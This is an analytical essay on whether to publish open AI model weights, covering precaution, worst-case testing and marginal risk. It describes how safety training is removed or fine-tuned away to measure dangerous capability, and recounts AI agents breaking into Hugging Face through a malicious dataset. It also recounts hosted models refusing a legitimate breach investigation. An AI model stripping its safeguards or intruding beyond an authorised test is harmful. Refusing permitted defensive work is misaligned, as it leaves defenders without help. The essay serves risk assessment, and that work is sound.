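In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list irreversibility as one of three economic effects that may support the principle. The others are the extra saving that uncertainty encourages and people's dislike of unknown odds. They also warn that interested parties can exploit scientific doubt, for instance to protect an industry from competition. A company that sells access to hosted models has such an interest when it calls for restrictions on open ones.

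Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that, taken seriously, it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market, for example, may cause deaths as well as prevent them. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

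The strong principle has the same problem with open weights. It forbids publishing them because they might help someone build a weapon. But withholding them might leave small hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their software, and an attack on one of them could kill patients. If any possible harm is enough to require proof of safety, the principle forbids withholding the weights too.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argued in *The Precautionary Principle and the Dilemma Objection* (2013) that a sensible version of the principle has to specify how severe a harm must be, and how much evidence for it there must be, to justify a precaution. People then have to apply the same standard to the precaution's side effects. If the standard that justifies a precaution would also forbid it, they should choose another precaution or another standard. The principle then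 no longer forbids everything, because some side effects are too mild or have too little evidence behind them to count.

Suppose the standard covers only harms that could kill more than 100,000 people and that have a plausible, well-studied cause. A model that could guide amateurs through making a pandemic virus might meet it, but withholding the weights for a few months probably would not, even if some hospitals were worse off. The principle would then favour withholding the weights and would not also forbid withholding them.

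Steel's reply works less well when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Greenblatt, for example, thinks open weights may make an AI takeover less likely. If the evidence for that benefit met the same standard, the principle would again forbid both releasing and withholding the weights, and the developer would have to compare the probabilities and losses.

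## What tests can show before a permanent release

Delaying a release is worth more if the developer spends the time on a test that could change its decision. For open weights, the developer has to estimate the most dangerous version of the model that anyone is likely to produce over its lifetime by removing its safeguards, training it further, and using better tools and cheaper computers.

Testing is easier for a provider that hosts a model, because it can test the whole service, including the filters, and test again after each change. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes significantly. Once the weights are public, other people make those changes, usually without telling the developer.

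The tester also has to decide how much skill to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks, from skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and groups with about as much money, data and expertise as the original developer. An open release reaches all of them. A professional team can publish a modified version of the model, so a test that assumes only amateur skills will underestimate what amateurs can eventually do.

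*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that hosted models have the same weakness. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. This is a good reason to run the same test on any hosted model that customers can fine-tune. But the provider can inspect customers' training examples and close the service if something goes wrong, so its test doesn't have to stay valid for as long.

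### Gains after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including giving it tools, prompting it better, organising several copies into an agent, choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. To compare these methods, the researchers estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" of each, which is how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement.

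In one case, developers taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1% of the computing needed for its original training. The model then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing in training. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Some techniques made the model at least 100 times as expensive to run. A small coding model that could try a million solutions to each problem outperformed one that was trained with about 100 times as much computing but could try only a thousand. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford that many attempts, so the same weights become more useful even if nobody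 improves them.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which may have reported the most favorable tests. Many of the gains were limited to one kind of task, and Davidson's team suspected that combining techniques would give a smaller gain than multiplying the individual gains together.

Later evidence is mixed. Further training made a large difference when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2's base into GLM-5.3, but OpenAI got very little extra hacking ability out of its open model gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this hidden potential as poorly understood in open-weight models. A developer can't rely on the average gain seen in other models and has to try to improve its own model.

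### Testing a model without its safeguards

The simplest step is to remove the safeguards and repeat the tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents software for doing this. The researchers tried it on two families of open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

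Researchers estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the rate at which it complied with dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons, by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. They defined the "safety gap" as the difference between this estimate before and after removing the model's safeguards.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, whereas the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely affected what the models knew. Accuracy on the biology test was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. If both complied 95% of the time, their combined scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05, whatever their size.

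A developer that tests only the safeguarded versions could conclude that a large model is no more dangerous than a small one. The difference in danger appears only when the tester removes the safeguards, and removing them took little computing. Fine-tuning the safeguards away made the models' answers to ordinary questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another method, which alters the weights without further training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

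The combined score measures danger only indirectly, because a model that passes a harmless biology quiz may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work. Two model families are also too few to establish a general rule about size. Removing refusals adds no new skills, so a tester also has to train the model for harmful tasks to find out what an ambitious attacker could achieve.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

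OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an imagined attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to almost never refuse unsafe requests, without harming its general abilities. They then made one version as good as they could at biology, using specialised data and practice with a web browser, and another as good as they could at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

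They compared these versions with rival open models and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help making known biological threats.

Training clearly raised the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert level. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one percentage point on a test of practical knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

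The hacking version barely improved. On professional-level puzzles its gain was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching through code in private, but an attacker who failed hundreds of times on a live network would probably attract attention. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which may be why extra hacking practice added so little.

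OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what AI could do. It did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers used fairly simple tools and little specialised data, so they may have missed the worst that gpt-oss could do.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, which included fine-tuning the model on data closer to the laboratory test that mattered most. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for the scores that would count as High, but it did not share or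 publish them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came.

The result is also less reassuring because the comparison is with o3. Zhang points out that on the practical-knowledge test, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If o3 was over the High threshold, which Greenblatt thought about 35% likely, scoring close to it would be concerning.

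METR's review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. A biology start-up might, without intending any harm, retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the result, giving others a much better starting point.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can make later misuse of a model harder by keeping the relevant knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

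The filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. One version removed all of these, about 8% to 9% of the documents. In another, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

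The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, such added safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

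One weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped against this, but no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information. They also noted that someone who can find the information can often read it without the model's help.

An attacker who can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can probably run more, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Good training data may be harder to get. The harmless test questions and documents used in this field cost more than $200,000 to produce, which an intelligence agency could easily pay but an amateur probably could not.

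The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a leading model asked to plan laboratory work. OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several kinds of biology data, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that the details of filtering probably matter, but developers publish too little about them for a precise comparison.

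Hacking is also a harder case than biology because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. A developer that removed this knowledge would lose one of the main benefits of an open release.

Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team considered filtering, or training data curation, one of the two most important techniques because it can reduce the risk of a release. The other was full-access audits, in which outside testers can modify the weights as an attacker would, because these can measure the risk that remains. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* presents these views as the team's best guesses.

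The team thought less of current methods for making a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning. Attackers can undo these protections in minutes with a few dozen examples. Filters published alongside a model are even easier to disable, though they can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. Other measures, such as releasing a model in stages and tracing modified copies, can help in combination. The institute's staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not a neutral judge of data filtering. It acknowledged that future research could change the ranking.

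Of the two leading measures, an audit can wait until the model is finished, but data filtering has to begin before training. If a company has already trained its model when it decides to publish the weights, it can't filter the data without paying to train the model again.

### Allowing for later improvements

Even an excellent audit can't include techniques that nobody has invented. A developer can allow for these with a safety margin, by setting the bar for release below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues give an early example from Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic counted a model as passing a dangerous task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

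A developer can use compute-equivalent gains to set a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the developer's earlier models gained 10 points for each tenfold increase in training computing. If later techniques improve the model as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would, they will add about 7 points, so the developer should release the model only if it scores below 73.

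| Expected later gain, as a multiple of training computing | Points added | Highest score for release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 73 |
| 20 | 13 | 67 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 |

The margin needs to cover only improvements that the test left out. A developer that has already fine-tuned its model for harm and given it the best tools can use a smaller margin than one that only asked the release version some questions. Developers should also consider how many more people will be able to afford this kind of fine-tuning later. If the price of computing halved every two years, training that cost $4 million at release would cost $500,000 six years later.

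We can check these estimates against past cases. GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on the Japanese institute's corrected test, so a margin big enough for a similar improvement would put the bar at about 40% of the danger level, far stricter than the 73 out of 80 in the table. Neither method is precise, because the compute-equivalent gains come mostly from older models and GLM-5.3 is a single case.

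The right margin also depends on how long the capability stays dangerous. If a model's hacking skills will be harmless in a year because defenders will have fixed the relevant flaws, the developer needs to allow for only a year of improvements. Knowledge about viruses may stay dangerous for decades, and nobody can predict improvements over that period well enough to calculate a margin. The model's lack of that knowledge, or strong defences outside the model, would then be better grounds for release than a low test score.

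A larger margin also causes more false alarms, so a developer should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. The release rule in the section on the cost of a miss sets a limit on the probability that a model is dangerous. If that probability already accounts for improvements others might make to the model later, the developer doesn't need a separate margin for them.

### Does worst-case testing amount to a ban?

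A critic might say that no open model could ever pass a worst-case test, because testers can always imagine a richer attacker, a better technique or another year of training. If a developer had to rule out every possible misuse, it could never publish any weights. Even *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning, says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

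The main evidence against this objection is that gpt-oss passed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the harmful versions and concluded that they had not reached the High threshold. A model could pass the test because OpenAI had limited the attacker's resources and decided what level of ability would be too dangerous. The limit on resources was reasonable because a group that could train an equally good model from scratch would gain much less from downloading gpt-oss.

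But one model's pass doesn't show that future models will pass. The researchers who tested gpt-oss expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates the Astra model as Critical for hacking, a level above High. A developer with an open model as capable as Astra could expect it to fail the test that gpt-oss passed. The test would then act as a ban on releasing that model, but only because the testers had found the danger they were looking for.

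The objection is stronger when it concerns the cost of testing. A university laboratory can't spend millions of dollars training its own model to do harm, and it doesn't have OpenAI's training systems. If a government required this test for every open model, many harmless models would go unreleased because their developers couldn't afford the test. Tse and colleagues avoid this by recommending the most intensive tests for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and simplified tests for models well below that level. Shared software can also reduce the cost. FAR.AI's toolkit can remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight advanced chips.

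Developers can also respond to an uncertain result by restricting a release rather than banning it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the approach the company followed for its open model Inkling. The company assesses the model and how well prepared the outside world is, then chooses the most open release that the evidence supports. A model that failed a worst-case test could still go to vetted researchers, who might find out whether the result was a false alarm.

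So far, developers have skipped possible tests more often than they have run into impossible ones. Dombrowski and colleagues examined open models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no public sign that the developers had tested them with the safeguards removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

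## Whether holding back one model keeps the capability from anyone

A developer may withhold a model because of test results, but this protects people only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a model can write working attacks on hospital software, and another company published an equally capable model last month. Attackers already have that company's model, so publishing a second one gives them little new help. The second release can't be undone either, but withholding the model would not have kept the capability from anyone.

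OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable safety tests. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers would have had to wait only those few weeks for about the same help.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people towards foreign providers and private machines that nobody monitors. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions, but neither involves withheld weights. An employee can open a banned chatbot in a browser, but an amateur who wants help with a virus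 may have no alternative to the withheld model.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The objection is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing it in six steps, separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
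2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals were sending phishing emails long before they had AI, for example.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds very little.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, including by using AI.
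6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

The researchers applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. But they found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models ran on ordinary laptops, could imitate a particular person after fine-tuning, and were much easier for non-experts to use.

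The judgement about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look weaker now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own. The framework can account for this, but somebody has to repeat the assessment as models improve.

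Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six didn't fully cover the steps. These studies might still have been right about the danger, but they couldn't show on their own that open models added to it. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what people can already get.

Developers can miss a capability even when they compare models carefully. If two models get the same score, the second may still have an ability that the test missed and the first model lacks, so a developer could wrongly conclude that publishing the second adds nothing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm a model could do, because others can fine-tune it later.

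### How small additions accumulate

Small increases in risk accumulate across releases. If each new open model raises the expected number of serious attacks by 10% over the previous model, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the expected number is 2.6 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it a slippery slope to judge each open release only against the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that steps that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial total risk.

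The choice of baseline determines whether anyone notices the increase in risk across successive models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the tenth model looks 10% worse than the post-AI baseline, while the pre-AI baseline shows the whole 160% increase. The paper found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes this inconsistency and notes that some developers compare their models with human performance instead.

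The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should use the post-AI baseline, because withholding it won't remove models that are already public. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know the total added by all releases. The warning about small steps doesn't apply when each release adds nothing, because ten such releases still add nothing in total.

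Few substitutes are so good that holding back a model makes no difference, though. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined policies that let AI companies weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Doing so leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at something the other does badly.

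Several developers can also together cause a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

A developer might even count substitutes that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so. For example, three developers might each publish a dangerous model because they expect the other two to publish, even if each would have held back had it trusted the others to do the same.

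### Who gets a substitute first

A substitute that arrives in a year is worth less to an attacker than one that is available today. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models how long a restriction delays three groups: skilled attackers, casual attackers, and defenders spread across many organisations. A developer can choose between four policies:

- controlled access, which means hosting the model or limiting it to approved users
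- access for selected defenders first, followed by publication of the weights
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

If the developer restricts the model, skilled attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might build their own model, distil a hosted one, buy access through a reseller or wait for a foreign release, and attackers might steal the weights. Commey's mathematical model combines these routes into a single rate for each group, λ. The group's average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it has a substitute by year *t* is 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Commey's baseline uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years.

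The model also discounts the future at a rate ρ. With the baseline value of 0.35, harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. Under restriction, a group has the capability for λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years, which rises with λ, so skilled attackers get more discounted time with it than defenders whenever their λ is higher. In the baseline, attackers have 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

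This result alone doesn't favour open release, because publishing the weights also gives skilled attackers access sooner and gives casual attackers access too. In the simplest version of the mathematical model, harm is proportional to what attackers can do. Suppose skilled attackers with immediate access would do 100 units of discounted harm. If they have to find a substitute, they do 100λ/(λ + ρ) units, so withholding the weights prevents 100ρ/(λ + ρ) units.

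Let *G* stand for everything else that changes if the developer publishes the weights instead of controlling access. It includes the gains to users and defenders, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses. Publishing is better when *G* is larger than the harm that withholding would prevent, which happens when the attackers' rate is above

λ* = ρ(100 − *G*)/*G*.

| Everything else that open release changes (*G*) | Threshold rate (λ*) | When open release is better |
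|---|---|---|
| −10 | None | Never |
| 10 | 3.15 | If skilled attackers wait less than 3.8 months on average |
| 20 | 1.40 | If they wait less than 8.6 months |
| 50 | 0.35 | If they wait less than 2.9 years |
| 110 | None | Always |

The values of *G* are invented, but the pattern follows from the model. If casual misuse or irreversible loss is large enough to make *G* negative, no threshold exists, and controlled access is better even if every skilled attacker already has a perfect substitute. Anyone raising the objection therefore has to show both that some attackers have other options and that the harm from everyone else is smaller than the benefits of publishing.

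### When a head start is too slow

If defenders with a head start of τ years finish their protections at a rate μ, the chance that they are ready before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>),

where λ is again the skilled attackers' rate. In one of Commey's examples, defenders have a rate of 0.5 and attackers a rate of 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start then gives defenders only about an 11% chance of finishing first. Even an unlimited head start would give them no more than 1 chance in 9, because attackers usually find a substitute long before defenders are ready.

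Defenders gain far more from working faster than from having extra time. If they needed two months on average instead of two years, a three-month head start would give them a 55% chance against the same attackers.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for head starts. It models a race in weekly rounds, in which defenders try to find and patch software flaws while attackers try to exploit them. Giving both sides a better AI model at once barely helped defenders, because they have to test a patch and wait for users to install it. Giving defenders the model first helped them much more. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start in a race over two flaws was 24 weeks.

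But attackers in this race can use only the previous generation of AI until the head start ends. In practice, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, within about five months of Anthropic giving its partners access. Attackers could have had a substitute before the 24 weeks were over. The figure is also rough because Landolt and colleagues took each side's success rates from a panel of experts simulated by an AI model.

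### What the 2,048 settings show

Commey also compared the four policies in a fuller version of the model, where a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate harm. The comparison covers the baseline and 2,048 other settings of thirteen inputs, including the rates, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of open access.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline (higher is better) | Share of settings in which the policy is best |
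|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey spread the settings evenly across chosen ranges without estimating how likely each setting is, so these shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded open weights come out best in 43.6% of those settings, but different ranges give different shares. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4%. The best two policies are nearly tied in 6.9% of the original settings.

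The settings are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of settings when skilled attackers' rate relative to defenders' is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it is in the highest quarter. Casual misuse makes a bigger difference, raising the share from 2.5% in its lowest quarter to 38.2% in its highest. Within these ranges, a developer deciding whether to control access would therefore learn more by estimating casual misuse than by estimating how fast an intelligence agency could find a substitute.

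The best head start in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

### Irreversibility as a one-time cost

The model represents irreversibility as a fixed loss that the developer's decision causes once, when the weights become public. In the baseline, this loss is 0.38 units for weights with safeguards, 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions and zero for controlled access. Casual misuse of the minimally restricted weights does 0.62 units of harm a year. In the baseline, the permanence of a release therefore does less harm than one year of casual misuse, although the yearly figures already include some losses from lasting access.

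A fixed cost can represent the danger of a missed capability. For instance, the 0.38 units could be the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing 3.8 units. But the developer in Commey's model already knows that the AI model is both dangerous and useful, and commits to a policy at the start. It therefore never withdraws a hosted model or cancels a planned publication because of something it has learned.

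In Commey's model, a head start reduces the expected loss from a missed capability only through discounting, because the developer publishes on schedule and the same loss comes later. This leaves out much of the reason for waiting. If a head start had a 50% chance of revealing a missed capability, and the developer would then keep the weights private, the expected loss would fall from 0.38 to 0.19 units. The model therefore undervalues hosting and head starts when a missed capability is likely and the developer would act on what it learned.

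The size of the cost is also an assumption. Across the 2,048 settings, the cost for safeguarded weights ranges only from 0.15 to 0.65 units. Someone who thinks a release could cause a pandemic might set it many times higher, and the reported shares would then have little bearing on that person's decision. Commey lists a better treatment of rare losses from permanently available weights as future work.

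### Who has no substitute

Open release makes the biggest difference to people who could not otherwise have got the capability. If a model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it adds *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> of its full usefulness to a group's expected capability in year *t*, because that is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year in the baseline, publication adds 39% for skilled attackers, 50% for defenders, and almost 100% for casual attackers, whose λ is close to zero.

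Casual attackers depend mainly on someone else publishing a substitute. Commey's model treats each group's wait for one as independent, but newly published weights become available to every group at once. Open models are a few months behind hosted ones at hacking, so one developer withholding its weights might delay casual attackers by about half a year. A longer delay would require several developers to withhold theirs.

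Safeguards on open weights can also stop some casual attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove such safeguards. Commey's baseline assumption is that safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse for as long as the weights are public. That is probably too optimistic for a popular model, because casual attackers can download a copy that someone else has altered, as they could with GLM-5.3.

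Hardware requirements delay access further for some people. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommends running the model on at least 64 advanced chips. An amateur would have to rent those chips or use the model through a company that hosts it.

How much one developer can achieve by holding back a model depends on the kind of attack. A state hacking group probably has other models and skilled staff, so withholding one model's weights will rarely stop it. A government weapons programme can hire virologists instead of relying on a model. But an amateur trying to make a virus may have no other source of patient, step-by-step help, and a single success could cause irreparable harm.

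## What holding a model back costs, and whether that can be undone

A developer that withholds a model's weights may delay an amateur attacker by some months, but it also keeps the weights from hospitals, security teams and researchers. The developer can publish them later, though how much harm that undoes depends on what people lost in the meantime.

| What people go without | What a later release restores | What it leaves lost |
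|---|---|---|
| Work on data that must stay in the building | The hospital or law firm can start the work | Cases that could not wait |
| Safety research and outside audits | Researchers can begin | Findings that would have changed an earlier decision |
| Tools for defending computers | Security teams get the model | Files that attackers have already stolen |
| A choice of suppliers | Customers can run their own copy | Money and time spent building on one provider's service |
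| Power over AI spread among many groups | Some of it, if anyone is still free to publish | Power that a few firms or states have made permanent |

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the uses where open models remain important. Many of these uses don't need the newest model. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company may manage well with an open-weight model from last year, so it loses only what the withheld model would have done better. When such substitutes exist, releasing a new model adds less benefit as well as less risk.

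Some of the medical losses from holding a model back may also be smaller than they look. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the view that clinical trials, which take years, limit the supply of new drugs more than discovery does. If so, giving a laboratory a better model three months late may not delay any treatment.

There is little evidence on how much poorer countries lose when a model's weights are withheld. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes how Ukraine is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model, so that it controls the adapted version instead of paying for a system it can't inspect. This shows a use for open weights, but not how much worse off Ukraine would be with a hosted model. A country with few advanced chips may get more from a cheap hosted service than from a large model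 it can't run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented loss to defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed uploads. Over a weekend they collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face detected them with help from an AI system that sorts security alerts.

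The agents left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's team tried to reconstruct the attack by sending this material, including real attack commands and malicious code, to leading hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

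The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and no attack data or passwords left the company.

At first Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its own closed models, which it had set to refuse fewer hacking requests for an internal test. Another company's safeguards had got in the way of the defence.

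Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that open models had let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, but defenders do benefit in an emergency from a model that nobody can block. Even Z.ai could not have withdrawn Hugging Face's copy, so the permanence of the release was an advantage here.

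David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, went further than the case supports when he concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. The commands an investigator needs to understand can also help an attacker, so a provider that dropped its filters would help both.

The case also doesn't show that developers should publish more capable models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough. An incident in which defenders tried the existing open models and failed would be a stronger argument against withholding a newer one. The saving of days is relative to Hugging Face's usual methods, not to a hosted model that carried out the requests.

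Providers could prevent some of these refusals by approving security teams in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack, and a small company may not think to apply until it needs help. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

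### When a concentration of power becomes permanent

A company or government that controls the most capable AI can decide who uses it and on what terms. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5, for example, users went without it for less than three weeks, so their loss was mostly temporary.

The loss could be permanent if the people in control used their position to stop others from catching up. A company might buy most of the available chips and lobby for rules that only it could meet. A government might use AI to watch its opponents so closely that nobody could organise against it. The weights could then become public only if the people who benefited from secrecy agreed to publish them, or if someone stole them.

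This means that both releasing a model and holding it back can have irreversible effects. As in Kolstad's work on pollution controls, the case for taking a precaution while waiting to learn more is weaker if the precaution causes permanent losses.

In the earlier example of a three-month hold, with a 0.5 chance of learning whether the model was dangerous, waiting was worth 10.3 units and publishing immediately was worth 8. Suppose a permanent concentration of power would mean a loss of 1,000 units, ten times the loss from publishing a dangerous model. Waiting is still better unless the hold raises the chance of that outcome by more than 0.23 percentage points.

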